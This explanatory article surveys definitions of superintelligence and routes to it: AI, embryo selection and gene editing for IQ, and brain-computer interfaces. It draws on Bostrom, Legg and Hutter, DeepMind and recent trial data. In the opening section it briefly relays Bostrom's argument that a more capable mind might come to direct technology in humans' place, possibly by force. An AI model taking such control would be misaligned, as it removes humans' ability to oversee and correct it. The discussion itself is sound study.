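# Routes to Superhuman Intelligence, and Whether Control of Technology Could Pass to Non-Human Minds

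## What would count as a mind beyond human intelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Nobody has built one, though current artificial intelligence (AI) systems already beat people at many separate tasks. Researchers have proposed several ways one could arise. Some start with people, by altering their genes, connecting their brains to computers, organising them and their machines into better teams, or copying a human brain into software. The remaining route is AI, which means building a new mind from scratch.

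In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humans dominate Earth because of their brains rather than their muscles or teeth. If he is right, a much more capable mind might come to direct technology in their place, either by force or because people left more and more to it. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "more intelligent" means, and writers on the subject have not all meant the same thing by it.

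### From Good's machine to Bostrom's five routes

The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers still quote this definition. It sets a high standard, because the machine has to surpass the cleverest individual at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good inferred that there would be an "intelligence explosion" of ever better machines.

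Good considered only machines. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, listed four ways in which technology might produce something more intelligent than a human: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close interfaces between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, a term that now also covers biological enhancement. He thought amplification was very likely an easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

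Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest", whatever that mind runs on. *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces this definition. Bostrom describes five routes to superintelligence, and two guides to the book, Katja Grace's *SRG 4* and *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, set out his view of each.

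| Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2014 | How far Bostrom thought the route could lead |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that "wake up" | Artificial intelligence | Full superintelligence |
| No separate entry | Whole brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain) | Full superintelligence |
| Biological improvement of the intellect | Biological enhancement | Perhaps a weak form of superintelligence |
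| Close interfaces between computers and people | Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely to reach superintelligence |
| Large computer networks and their users | Networks and organisations | Possibly superintelligence; also a help to work on AI and emulation |

The lists match fairly well, except that Bostrom's adds emulation. An emulation would run on a computer, so it could go under Vinge's first heading, but it would start out as a copy of a person, so it doesn't fit neatly under either machines or people. The network entries also differ in scope, because Bostrom's includes better incentives and less bureaucracy, which don't require computers.

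### Faster, more numerous, better

Listing the routes leaves open what the resulting mind would be better at. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Grace, in *Superintelligence 5*, explains by analogy with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* repeat Bostrom's example of an emulated brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

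A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. It does best on work that people can divide into parts and check separately. Grace illustrates its limits with the example of looking up a fact. One person thinking ten times faster finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side gain only a little speed.

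A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, just as humans can do things other animals cannot. It need not be fast. Bostrom thought each form would suit different tasks at first, but that any of them could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results.

Vinge had made a simpler distinction, between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. Weak superhumanity meant a human-equivalent mind running fast, which corresponds to Bostrom's speed form. Strong superhumanity meant something more than added speed, which Vinge admitted was hard to describe, and it is close to Bostrom's quality form. Vinge had no separate category for the collective form, although he suspected that a strongly superhuman mind would turn out to be a society of very competent parts. If he was right, organising a large number of parts properly could be one way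 to achieve quality.

### A score for any agent

All these definitions use humans as the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted one that would apply equally to a person, an animal and a program. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they distilled psychologists' definitions into one: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments".

To turn this into a number they treat everything as an exchange of signals. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is simply a number for how well things are going. In their example a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are badly biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Seemingly any game, test or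 practical problem fits the same mould. The score then adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of computable environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a million.

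The weights reflect Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits these four numbers but continues with 58, which would be marked wrong on any intelligence test.

Critics have objected most strongly to this point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's performance in them hardly affects its score. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the score depends on the choice of reference machine, as Leike and Hutter made explicit in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions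 of Optimality* (2015). Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a rougher test.

So the formula is no use for ranking next year's models, but it does give a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum that extends past humans. The continuum runs from simple reactive programs to AIXI, Hutter's mathematically ideal agent, which no computer could run, and nothing in the formula places humans near the top.

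### DeepMind's working definitions

Legg and Hutter returned to the question with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper keeps the continuum and marks two rough points on it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Since present models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI will be well above human level at many things. ASI, artificial superintelligence, is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

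Their yardstick for the second point is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat this group, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The 2010 cutoff fixes the human baseline, which would otherwise rise as people's tools improved. Without it, humans could in the extreme case match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it made no difference to the results. They decided against this, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. People would still be needed to get outputs from the system that people find worthwhile.

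ASI is thus a stricter term than superintelligence. An enhanced human could be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and so could a machine that far outclassed every individual but not a whole research field, though neither would be an ASI.

### Four hard cases

Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and wondered whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, because speed only lets a mind do more of what it can already do. Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence allows for this by requiring the full range of human abilities first. The Legg-Hutter score correctly rates the fast dog the same as the slow one, but only because agent and environment take turns and the score does not count thinking time. It therefore also rates a human running a million times faster the same as an ordinary human, which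 seems wrong. DeepMind's yardstick is thirty thousand experts working for ten years, which amounts to 300,000 years of thought. The fast human could do that much thinking in under four months, but whether the result would beat the yardstick depends on whether one person, given the time, could master what thirty thousand specialists know.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, raises the opposite problem because it is superb at Go and does nothing else. Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences of this sort, and *AI as IA* puts IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in the same class. Genewein and colleagues rule AlphaGo out as an ASI, for a reason Legg and Hutter had given with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. The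 case does not settle how many gaps a general system may have. Good's "all" permits none, "virtually all" leaves it to judgement, and the Legg-Hutter sum lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another. This will matter in practice, because real systems may well be far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

Definitions of superintelligence disagree about what counts as one mind as well as how good it has to be. A large company can do things that no individual could, but Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Grace makes a similar point about speed. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but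 whatever thinking the company as a whole contributed went into its procedures months or years before. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to collective superintelligence, and adds that Bostrom reserves that term for much more powerful systems. His wording excludes every existing company because it requires performance far beyond any current system. DeepMind's definition allows collectives, and a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A company doesn't meet that definition because an ASI must outperform groups of about a company's size.

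The last case also comes from Vinge, who judged in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even one without a network connection, could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Few people would call that pair a superintelligence. How the pair is classified depends on where one draws the boundary of the mind. The Legg-Hutter definition treats person and workstation together as one agent, since what goes on inside an agent is irrelevant. DeepMind's yardstick counts the workstation as a tool on the human side of the comparison, which includes tools only up to 2010. Because a test has a maximum score, full marks would not show how far the pair's ability exceeds what it measures.

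### Why IQ cannot serve as the scale

An IQ of 1,000 would be a poor way to describe a superintelligence, because testers calculate IQ by comparing people with one another. Alfred Binet's 1905 test gave children thirty short tasks and compared each child with others of the same age. The original quotient divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15.

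A modern IQ is therefore a rank within a population. On the IQ curve, a score above 200 would occur in about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, so there are too few people to calibrate a test at that level. An IQ of 1,000 does not correspond to anything. The reference group also changes. Grace notes that average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so the same performance earns a lower score against newer norms. Legg and Hutter gave up on IQ for machines for both reasons: some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with every technical advance.

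IQ is still meaningful for humans. Scores are stable and predict academic performance well, and people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman called *g*. But that correlation was found in humans, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system's excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assuming broad ability beyond that kind of task. It also argues that a system's strange errors do not by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence.

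In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor raised a related objection to Bostrom's book. He argued that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean three different things: the ability to do most of what human minds do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. The idea that intelligence could grow in proportion to itself requires a measurable quantity. The claim that a superintelligent machine would be good at science, persuasion and hacking requires the whole human range of abilities, and Fodor saw no reason to think that a single quantity underlies that range. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once even if no such quantity exists. That seems right, but it leaves open how fast the abilities would improve and whether they would improve together.

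## Raising human intelligence through genetics

Researchers who study genetic enhancement give their estimates in IQ points, a scale that works for people but poorly for a superintelligence. Differences in IQ are highly heritable and depend on thousands of variants, places in the genome where people carry different versions of the DNA. Almost all variants have tiny effects, so nobody can raise intelligence much by changing one gene. But an embryo could in principle carry far more of the helpful versions than anyone alive does, so this route attracts people who hope for very large gains.

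Clinics can already choose among embryos without altering them. Current estimates put the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about six or seven IQ points. A much larger gain would require eggs and sperm made from stem cells, or the ability to edit hundreds of genetic variants at once, and neither is ready for use in people.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps. Five to seven days after fertilisation, a technician removes a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo. A laboratory reads DNA from across the genome, often using the parents' DNA to fill in what the small sample misses. Software then computes a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the variants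 associated with the trait, each weighted by its estimated effect. The embryo with the best score is transferred to the uterus.

The weights come from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers test each variant in hundreds of thousands of people to see whether carriers score higher or lower on the trait. Most of the variants in a score are associated with the trait only because they sit close to an unknown causal variant and are usually inherited with it.

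American companies have sold polygenic screening for disease risk for several years. As of 2024, the number of couples who had used one of them, Genomic Prediction, was in the low hundreds. Fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready, according to the scoping review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

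### How much the best embryo gains

The gain depends on the number of embryos, how much they differ, and how well the score predicts IQ.

Embryos from one couple differ less in their genetic scores than strangers do. A child's score is the average of the two parents' scores, moved up or down by the random draw of one gene copy from each parental pair. If scores have a variance of 1 in the population and people pair up at random, the parents' average has a variance of 1/2 and the random draw supplies the other half. Only the random draw differs between embryos of the same couple, so the standard deviation of their scores is 1/√2, or about 71% of the population's. This percentage is lower if partners resemble each other genetically, as they do to some extent for height and education.

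Let $i(n)$ be the average value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of $n$ embryos then stands $i(n)/\sqrt{2}$ population standard deviations above the family average on the score. Let $\beta$ be the number of standard deviations by which IQ rises for each standard deviation of the score. Since one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points,

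$$\text{expected gain}=i(n)\times\beta\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For ten embryos, $i$ is 1.54. With $\beta$ = 0.405, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random is 1.54 × 0.405 × 15 / 1.414, or about 6.6 points. With $\beta$ = 0.45, it is about 7.3. A gain of seven points would move a child from the 50th percentile to roughly the 68th.

| Embryos | $i(n)$ | Gain if $\beta$ = 0.405 | Gain if $\beta$ = 0.45 |
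|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Choosing from ten embryos instead of two adds more than four IQ points, while choosing from a thousand instead of ten adds only seven or eight. Even *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, gives similar figures (about 6 points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and 11.5 from two hundred) and concludes that larger gains need a better technique.

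Even ten embryos is optimistic, since a typical IVF cycle yields about five viable ones. The share of embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes rises from 35% when the mother is 35 to 60% when she is 40, and some embryos with good scores will not lead to a birth. Parents may also care about more than IQ. If they give equal weight to several unrelated traits, the gain in each is divided by the square root of the number of traits, so selecting for four traits halves each gain.

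### Tests on siblings

Nobody can measure the gain directly until selected children have grown up, so researchers use substitutes. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults. Their IQ score explained 4.3% of the variance in a group of 919 young Greek men. Selecting on it gave an average gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. (They put the gain from 1,000 embryos at only 1.7 times the gain from ten, but this relied on an approximate formula. The exact values of $i$ give 2.1.)

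They also studied 28 large families, averaging nearly ten grown-up children each, and treated the siblings as if they had been embryos in one IVF cycle. They had no IQ data for these families, so they used height, which the score predicted much more accurately. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and was shorter than the family average in 5. The average gain matched the theory, but any one couple could easily be disappointed. For IQ, they calculated the effect of choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos with a score that explained 15% of the variance. A child of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below 100.

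A score can also predict differences between strangers for reasons that don't apply to embryos. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a variant that made parents more studious would be associated with their children's test results even if it did nothing in the children. Ancestry and the choice of partners can also produce misleading associations. Comparing siblings is a fairer test because they share parents and ancestry.

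*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) pooled data on 178,076 siblings from 19 studies. Associations between genetic variants and cognitive ability were 22% smaller when the study compared siblings instead of unrelated people, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 37%. The share of variance in cognitive ability that common variants could explain fell from 24% to 14%, though the 14% is a rough figure because the data on cognitive ability covered only about 28,000 people. Associations with years of education shrank more, by 47%.

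In 2026 Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, published results for a stronger genetic score for intelligence. Its researchers trained the score on UK Biobank, a large British health study, after setting aside the siblings in it. They then tested it on 4,642 pairs of those siblings, who had taken a reasoning test of 13 questions. Between strangers, a difference of one standard deviation in the score predicted a difference of 0.406 standard deviations on the test. The score therefore explained 16.4% of the variance in test results, while earlier scores had explained no more than 10%. Between siblings, the predicted difference fell from 0.406 to 0.355 standard deviations. In a second sample, 736 sibling pairs aged nine and ten from the American ABCD study, it fell from 0.380 to 0.363.

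A short test is a noisy measure of ability, and noise weakens correlations. When people retake the UK Biobank test, their two results correlate at only 0.607. Dividing the sibling figure of 0.355 by the square root of this reliability gives 0.456, and combining both samples gives about 0.45, the higher value in the table. The lower value, 0.405, is the uncorrected figure for strangers. Differences in upbringing raise it and test noise lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. The most cautious choice is the uncorrected sibling figure, which gives 5.8 points for ten embryos. Correcting for noise is reasonable because embryos differ in ability, not in their future luck on a test, but the result depends on estimating the noise correctly.

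Herasight has an interest in reporting high accuracy, and it withheld the method for building the score as a trade secret. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejection for that reason, and the editor acknowledged that outsiders could not verify the headline accuracy. The researchers repeated their analysis with a score built from published data, and the results support their general claim about siblings but not the 16.4%. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the training sample. It kept about 66% of its effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 children.

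### Gusev's objections

The geneticist Sasha Gusev set out the sceptical case in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He treats the 14% that Howe and colleagues found between siblings as a ceiling, because more data can bring a score closer to it but not past it. With a score that reached the ceiling, choosing among ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points. With the scores available when he wrote, which explained 4.9%, he expected about 3.5 points. By comparison, the same person's IQ differs by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart.

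Herasight's result is mostly consistent with this ceiling. The uncorrected sibling figure of 0.355 corresponds to 12.6% of the variance, just under 14%. It exceeds the ceiling only after correction for noise, and the ceiling should be corrected in the same way. If the tests that Howe and colleagues used were as noisy as UK Biobank's, the 14% would become about 23%, and the limit for ten embryos would rise from 6 points to almost 8. Gusev's and Herasight's estimates for ten embryos are therefore perhaps a point or two apart.

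A better reply is that the ceiling applies only to common variants. Whole-genome studies suggest that common and rare variants together could explain 33% to 40% of the variation in cognitive ability. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, uses the 33% figure and calculates a maximum gain of 9 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. No existing genetic score predicts that well, and building one would take far more sequenced genomes than researchers have.

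Gusev's next objection is that what these scores measure is poorly understood. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* (Young and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of only 0.49 between the direct effects of variants on cognitive ability and the effects that standard studies report. Variants associated with higher ability when parents carry them also tended to go with lower ability in the children who inherit them. Gusev takes this as a sign of some unidentified distortion, which could produce surprises in later generations, rather than as evidence that genes work in opposite directions in parents and children. Sibling tests partly answer the objection, because embryo selection depends on how well a score distinguishes between siblings, whatever the score measures, but they can't rule out surprises among grandchildren.

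He also warns that variants associated with higher IQ tend to be associated with a higher risk of autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and with lower conscientiousness (−0.25). He estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education would raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. Herasight's researchers looked for such effects in the American children, and the results were mostly good. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no increase in autistic symptoms. But the researchers compared children from different families, a method they had criticised when it was used for IQ.

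Finally, Gusev doubts that the extra IQ points would be worth much. He found little evidence that IQ itself improves health, and he notes that schooling raises IQ without any genetic test. The newer data count somewhat against him on this point. Among siblings, a Herasight score one standard deviation higher went with 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 standard deviations more family income, but no measurable difference in happiness. These effects are modest, but parents might reasonably want them.

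### Repeating selection in the laboratory

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom asked in 2014 how far selection could go with a perfect genetic predictor. They assumed that siblings' genetic potential for IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which follows if genes explain half of the variance in IQ and their effects add up. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that, on this assumption, the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points. By the same arithmetic, the best of a thousand gains about 24, so returns diminish even with a perfect predictor.

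Shulman and Bostrom's solution was to repeat the selection several times, a method Shulman had first described in 2009. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory picks the best embryos, takes stem cells from them, and turns these into eggs and sperm. It then combines the eggs and sperm to make new embryos and picks the best again. No child is born between rounds, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the new eggs and sperm would mature in six months or less. Ten rounds could therefore take about five years, while ordinary breeding would need ten human generations.

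If every round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add 58 and ten would add 115. At Herasight's 7.3 points a round, ten would add 73. Real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation as the embryos come to share the best variants. The score would also lose accuracy, since repeated crossing separates the variants it counts from the unknown ones that actually affect intelligence. Inbreeding is another risk, and avoiding it requires many donors, which would make the final children less closely related to the couple who raise them.

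In the abstract of their paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper*, Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but "likely not drastic" effects over fifty years. They thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes". Scientists have made working eggs this way in mice, but Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that the technique was not close to use in human reproduction. A second round of selection requires these cells, and EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* names the difficulty of making them as the main technical obstacle.

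### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing could write in the preferred variant at each chosen site, whereas selection can only use the combinations that chance provides. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated how much this might reduce disease risk. Changing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Changing only five would lower "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations. Ten edits would reduce the risk of depression only from 15% to 9%.

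Cholesterol responds so strongly to editing because almost nobody carries some of the variants that protect against high levels. Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, though they think editing could conceivably change it on a large scale. Intelligence probably resembles depression more than cholesterol, because its common variants have such small effects. A typical common variant shifts a trait by less than 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ means less than 0.15 points. A hundred changed copies would then add at most 15 points, about as much as choosing from a thousand embryos using today's best score.

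Visscher and colleagues think that in about thirty years it might become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants. Current tools can make dozens of edits in a cell, but not with the precision needed for an embryo, and they sometimes cut the genome in the wrong place. Researchers also don't know which variants to change. A genetic score can use a variant that has no effect on a trait but lies near one that does, and editing the first wouldn't change the trait. If a fifth of the chosen variants were wrong in this way, and the rest had effects of similar size, the gain in a trait like IQ would be a fifth smaller, and the mistaken edits might cause other harm.

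Companies have nonetheless started work on embryo editing. The San Francisco start-up Preventive raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic screening, is paying for academic research on editing. Bootstrap Bio closed because it could not raise more money, and Manhattan Genomics closed after a dispute between its founders. Neither had published a breakthrough. Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the new company's efforts to show that it can repair disease-causing genes safely.

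These companies say they aim to prevent inherited disease, although some of their supporters also hope to influence intelligence. Correcting one known fault is a much smaller task than changing hundreds of variants with uncertain effects, so the companies' progress is little guide to when the larger task will be possible. It would still show whether edited embryos can grow into healthy children.

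### Beyond the observed range

Hopes for extraordinary intelligence depend on small genetic effects continuing to add up. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* argues that the possibility "follows directly from the genetic basis of intelligence". A simplified calculation shows why. If 10,000 variants had equal effects and a person had a 50% chance of carrying the helpful form of each, the average person would have 5,000 helpful variants, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

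The calculation shows how much unused variation exists but can't predict how a brain would respond. Researchers estimate the effects of variants from living people, who nearly all lie within a few standard deviations of the average. Within that range, adding the effects together works well, and Visscher and colleagues note that most genetic variation in humans and laboratory organisms is additive. They also note that harmful interactions between rare variants might never show up in such data, because hardly anyone carries those variants together. Variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has worked against them and that big changes often do damage.

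Livestock breeders have raised milk yields and growth rates enormously, which suggests that adding together the effects of many genetic variants can change a trait a great deal. But as Karavani and colleagues point out, this selection also left dairy cattle and broiler chickens with serious health problems. Breeders can discard animals that turn out badly, but nobody could treat children that way, so a responsible programme would have to proceed in small steps and wait to see how each group of children fared.

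### The law and the twenty-year wait

Many countries restrict embryo selection by law. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2019, much of Europe allowed genetic testing of embryos only for serious medical conditions, and Israel and China did not permit selection for traits such as IQ. The United States had no such restriction, and Capalbo and colleagues still described embryo testing there as unregulated in 2024. Gene editing has met much stronger resistance. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited two babies to resist HIV, a Chinese court sent him to prison and many scientists called for a moratorium.

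These attitudes may not hold everywhere. Visscher and colleagues cite an international survey in which 64% of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Visscher and colleagues also suggest that governments might come to allow enhancement for fear of falling behind rival countries.

Even if the law changed, genetically enhanced children would still take about two decades to grow up. An embryo selected in 2027 will turn twenty in 2047. If polygenic editing arrives on the schedule that Visscher and colleagues suggest, the first people to benefit from it will reach adulthood around 2075. Iterated selection could move faster once the stem-cell techniques exist, but the resulting children would need just as long to grow up. Anyone who hopes that enhanced people will help make superintelligent AI safe has to allow for that delay.

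Treating adults would avoid the wait, but no known drug or gene therapy comes close to the necessary effect. Stimulants such as caffeine mainly help people stay alert, not reason at a higher level. British and American regulators have approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, but it changes blood cells and works through a single genetic switch with a large effect. Intelligence involves thousands of variants, and the brain is hard to reach. Many of those variants probably act while the brain is developing, in which case editing them in an adult would be too late.

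## Linking brains directly to computers

A brain-computer interface sends signals from the brain to a computer, or from a computer to the brain. Surgeons can implant one in an adult, so this route avoids the twenty-year wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up. No implant has yet made anyone more intelligent, but the fastest ones let people who have lost their speech produce 75 to 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

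Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, hopes that later devices will do that by giving people a fast link to AI. Bostrom thought this unlikely, mainly because he doubted that a slow connection is what holds people back.

### From brain signals to words

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Neuralink places its electrodes. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews very fine threads carrying the electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. A coin-sized device then sends the signals wirelessly to a computer.

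A person tries to move or speak, and software works out which movement their brain activity corresponds to. It does not read thoughts in general. It learns from examples in which the intended words are already known. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that needed as few as 30 practice sentences. Two paralysed people tried to press the keys of an ordinary keyboard, the software predicted the letters, and a language model turned them into likely words. One reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. That is 110 characters a minute, compared with 90 for an earlier implant that decoded imagined handwriting, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

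Speech implants decode attempts to move the lips, tongue and jaw. Because they rely on movements people already know how to make, they are unlikely to be much faster than healthy speech.

Sensors outside the skull avoid surgery but pick up a blurrier signal. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands that are supposed to measure pupils' attention, though *AI as IA* notes that researchers question how reliable such devices are.

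### Sending signals into the brain

To send information into the nervous system, a device has to stimulate it. Cochlear implants have done this for decades by turning sound into electrical pulses in the auditory nerve. MIT Technology Review's *The next generation of bionic hands is here* (2026) describes a more recent example, an experimental prosthetic hand that lets its first home user, Avi Davidson, feel his wife's hand in his own.

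Vinge explained in 1993 why fast input would be difficult. At low speeds, the electrodes need not reach exactly the right neurons, because the brain can learn to use whatever signals it gets. He estimated that a link into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new pathway would be much harder than using an existing one. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming, and proposed trying this in animals. In humans, it would again mean waiting twenty years for the child to grow up.

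The line between restoring an ability and exceeding the normal range is not always sharp. *AI as IA* describes some treatments as "therapeutic enhancements". A paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought has regained the use of a computer, but in a way that healthy people can't match. This doesn't improve the person's reasoning. For an implant to lead towards superintelligence, it would have to let its user solve problems they could not solve with an ordinary computer.

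### What the trials had shown by late 2026

Casey Harrell, 47, has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and his speech is very hard to understand. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in his brain in 2023. He has since used them at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicating at an average of 56 words a minute. In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got over 99% of words right. Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. He can run the system without researchers present, and it has allowed him to keep working.

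Neuralink put its first implant into a patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. At one point only 10% to 15% of his electrodes were working, but he could still control a cursor and play chess. In the second patient 39% worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The company had 21 users by January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

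In October 2026 Neuralink also released early results from a speech trial. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) adds that the trial will have about six participants and mainly tests safety. The company did not say whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was speaking freely.

University teams had reached similar speeds three years earlier. A Stanford implant produced 62 words a minute, according to the university's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, though 23.8% of the words were wrong. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute the same year, according to 江流川's Chinese comparison of speech implants, *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026). Speed has hardly changed since then, but accuracy has improved greatly, and Harrell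 has shown that a speech implant can work at home for almost two years.

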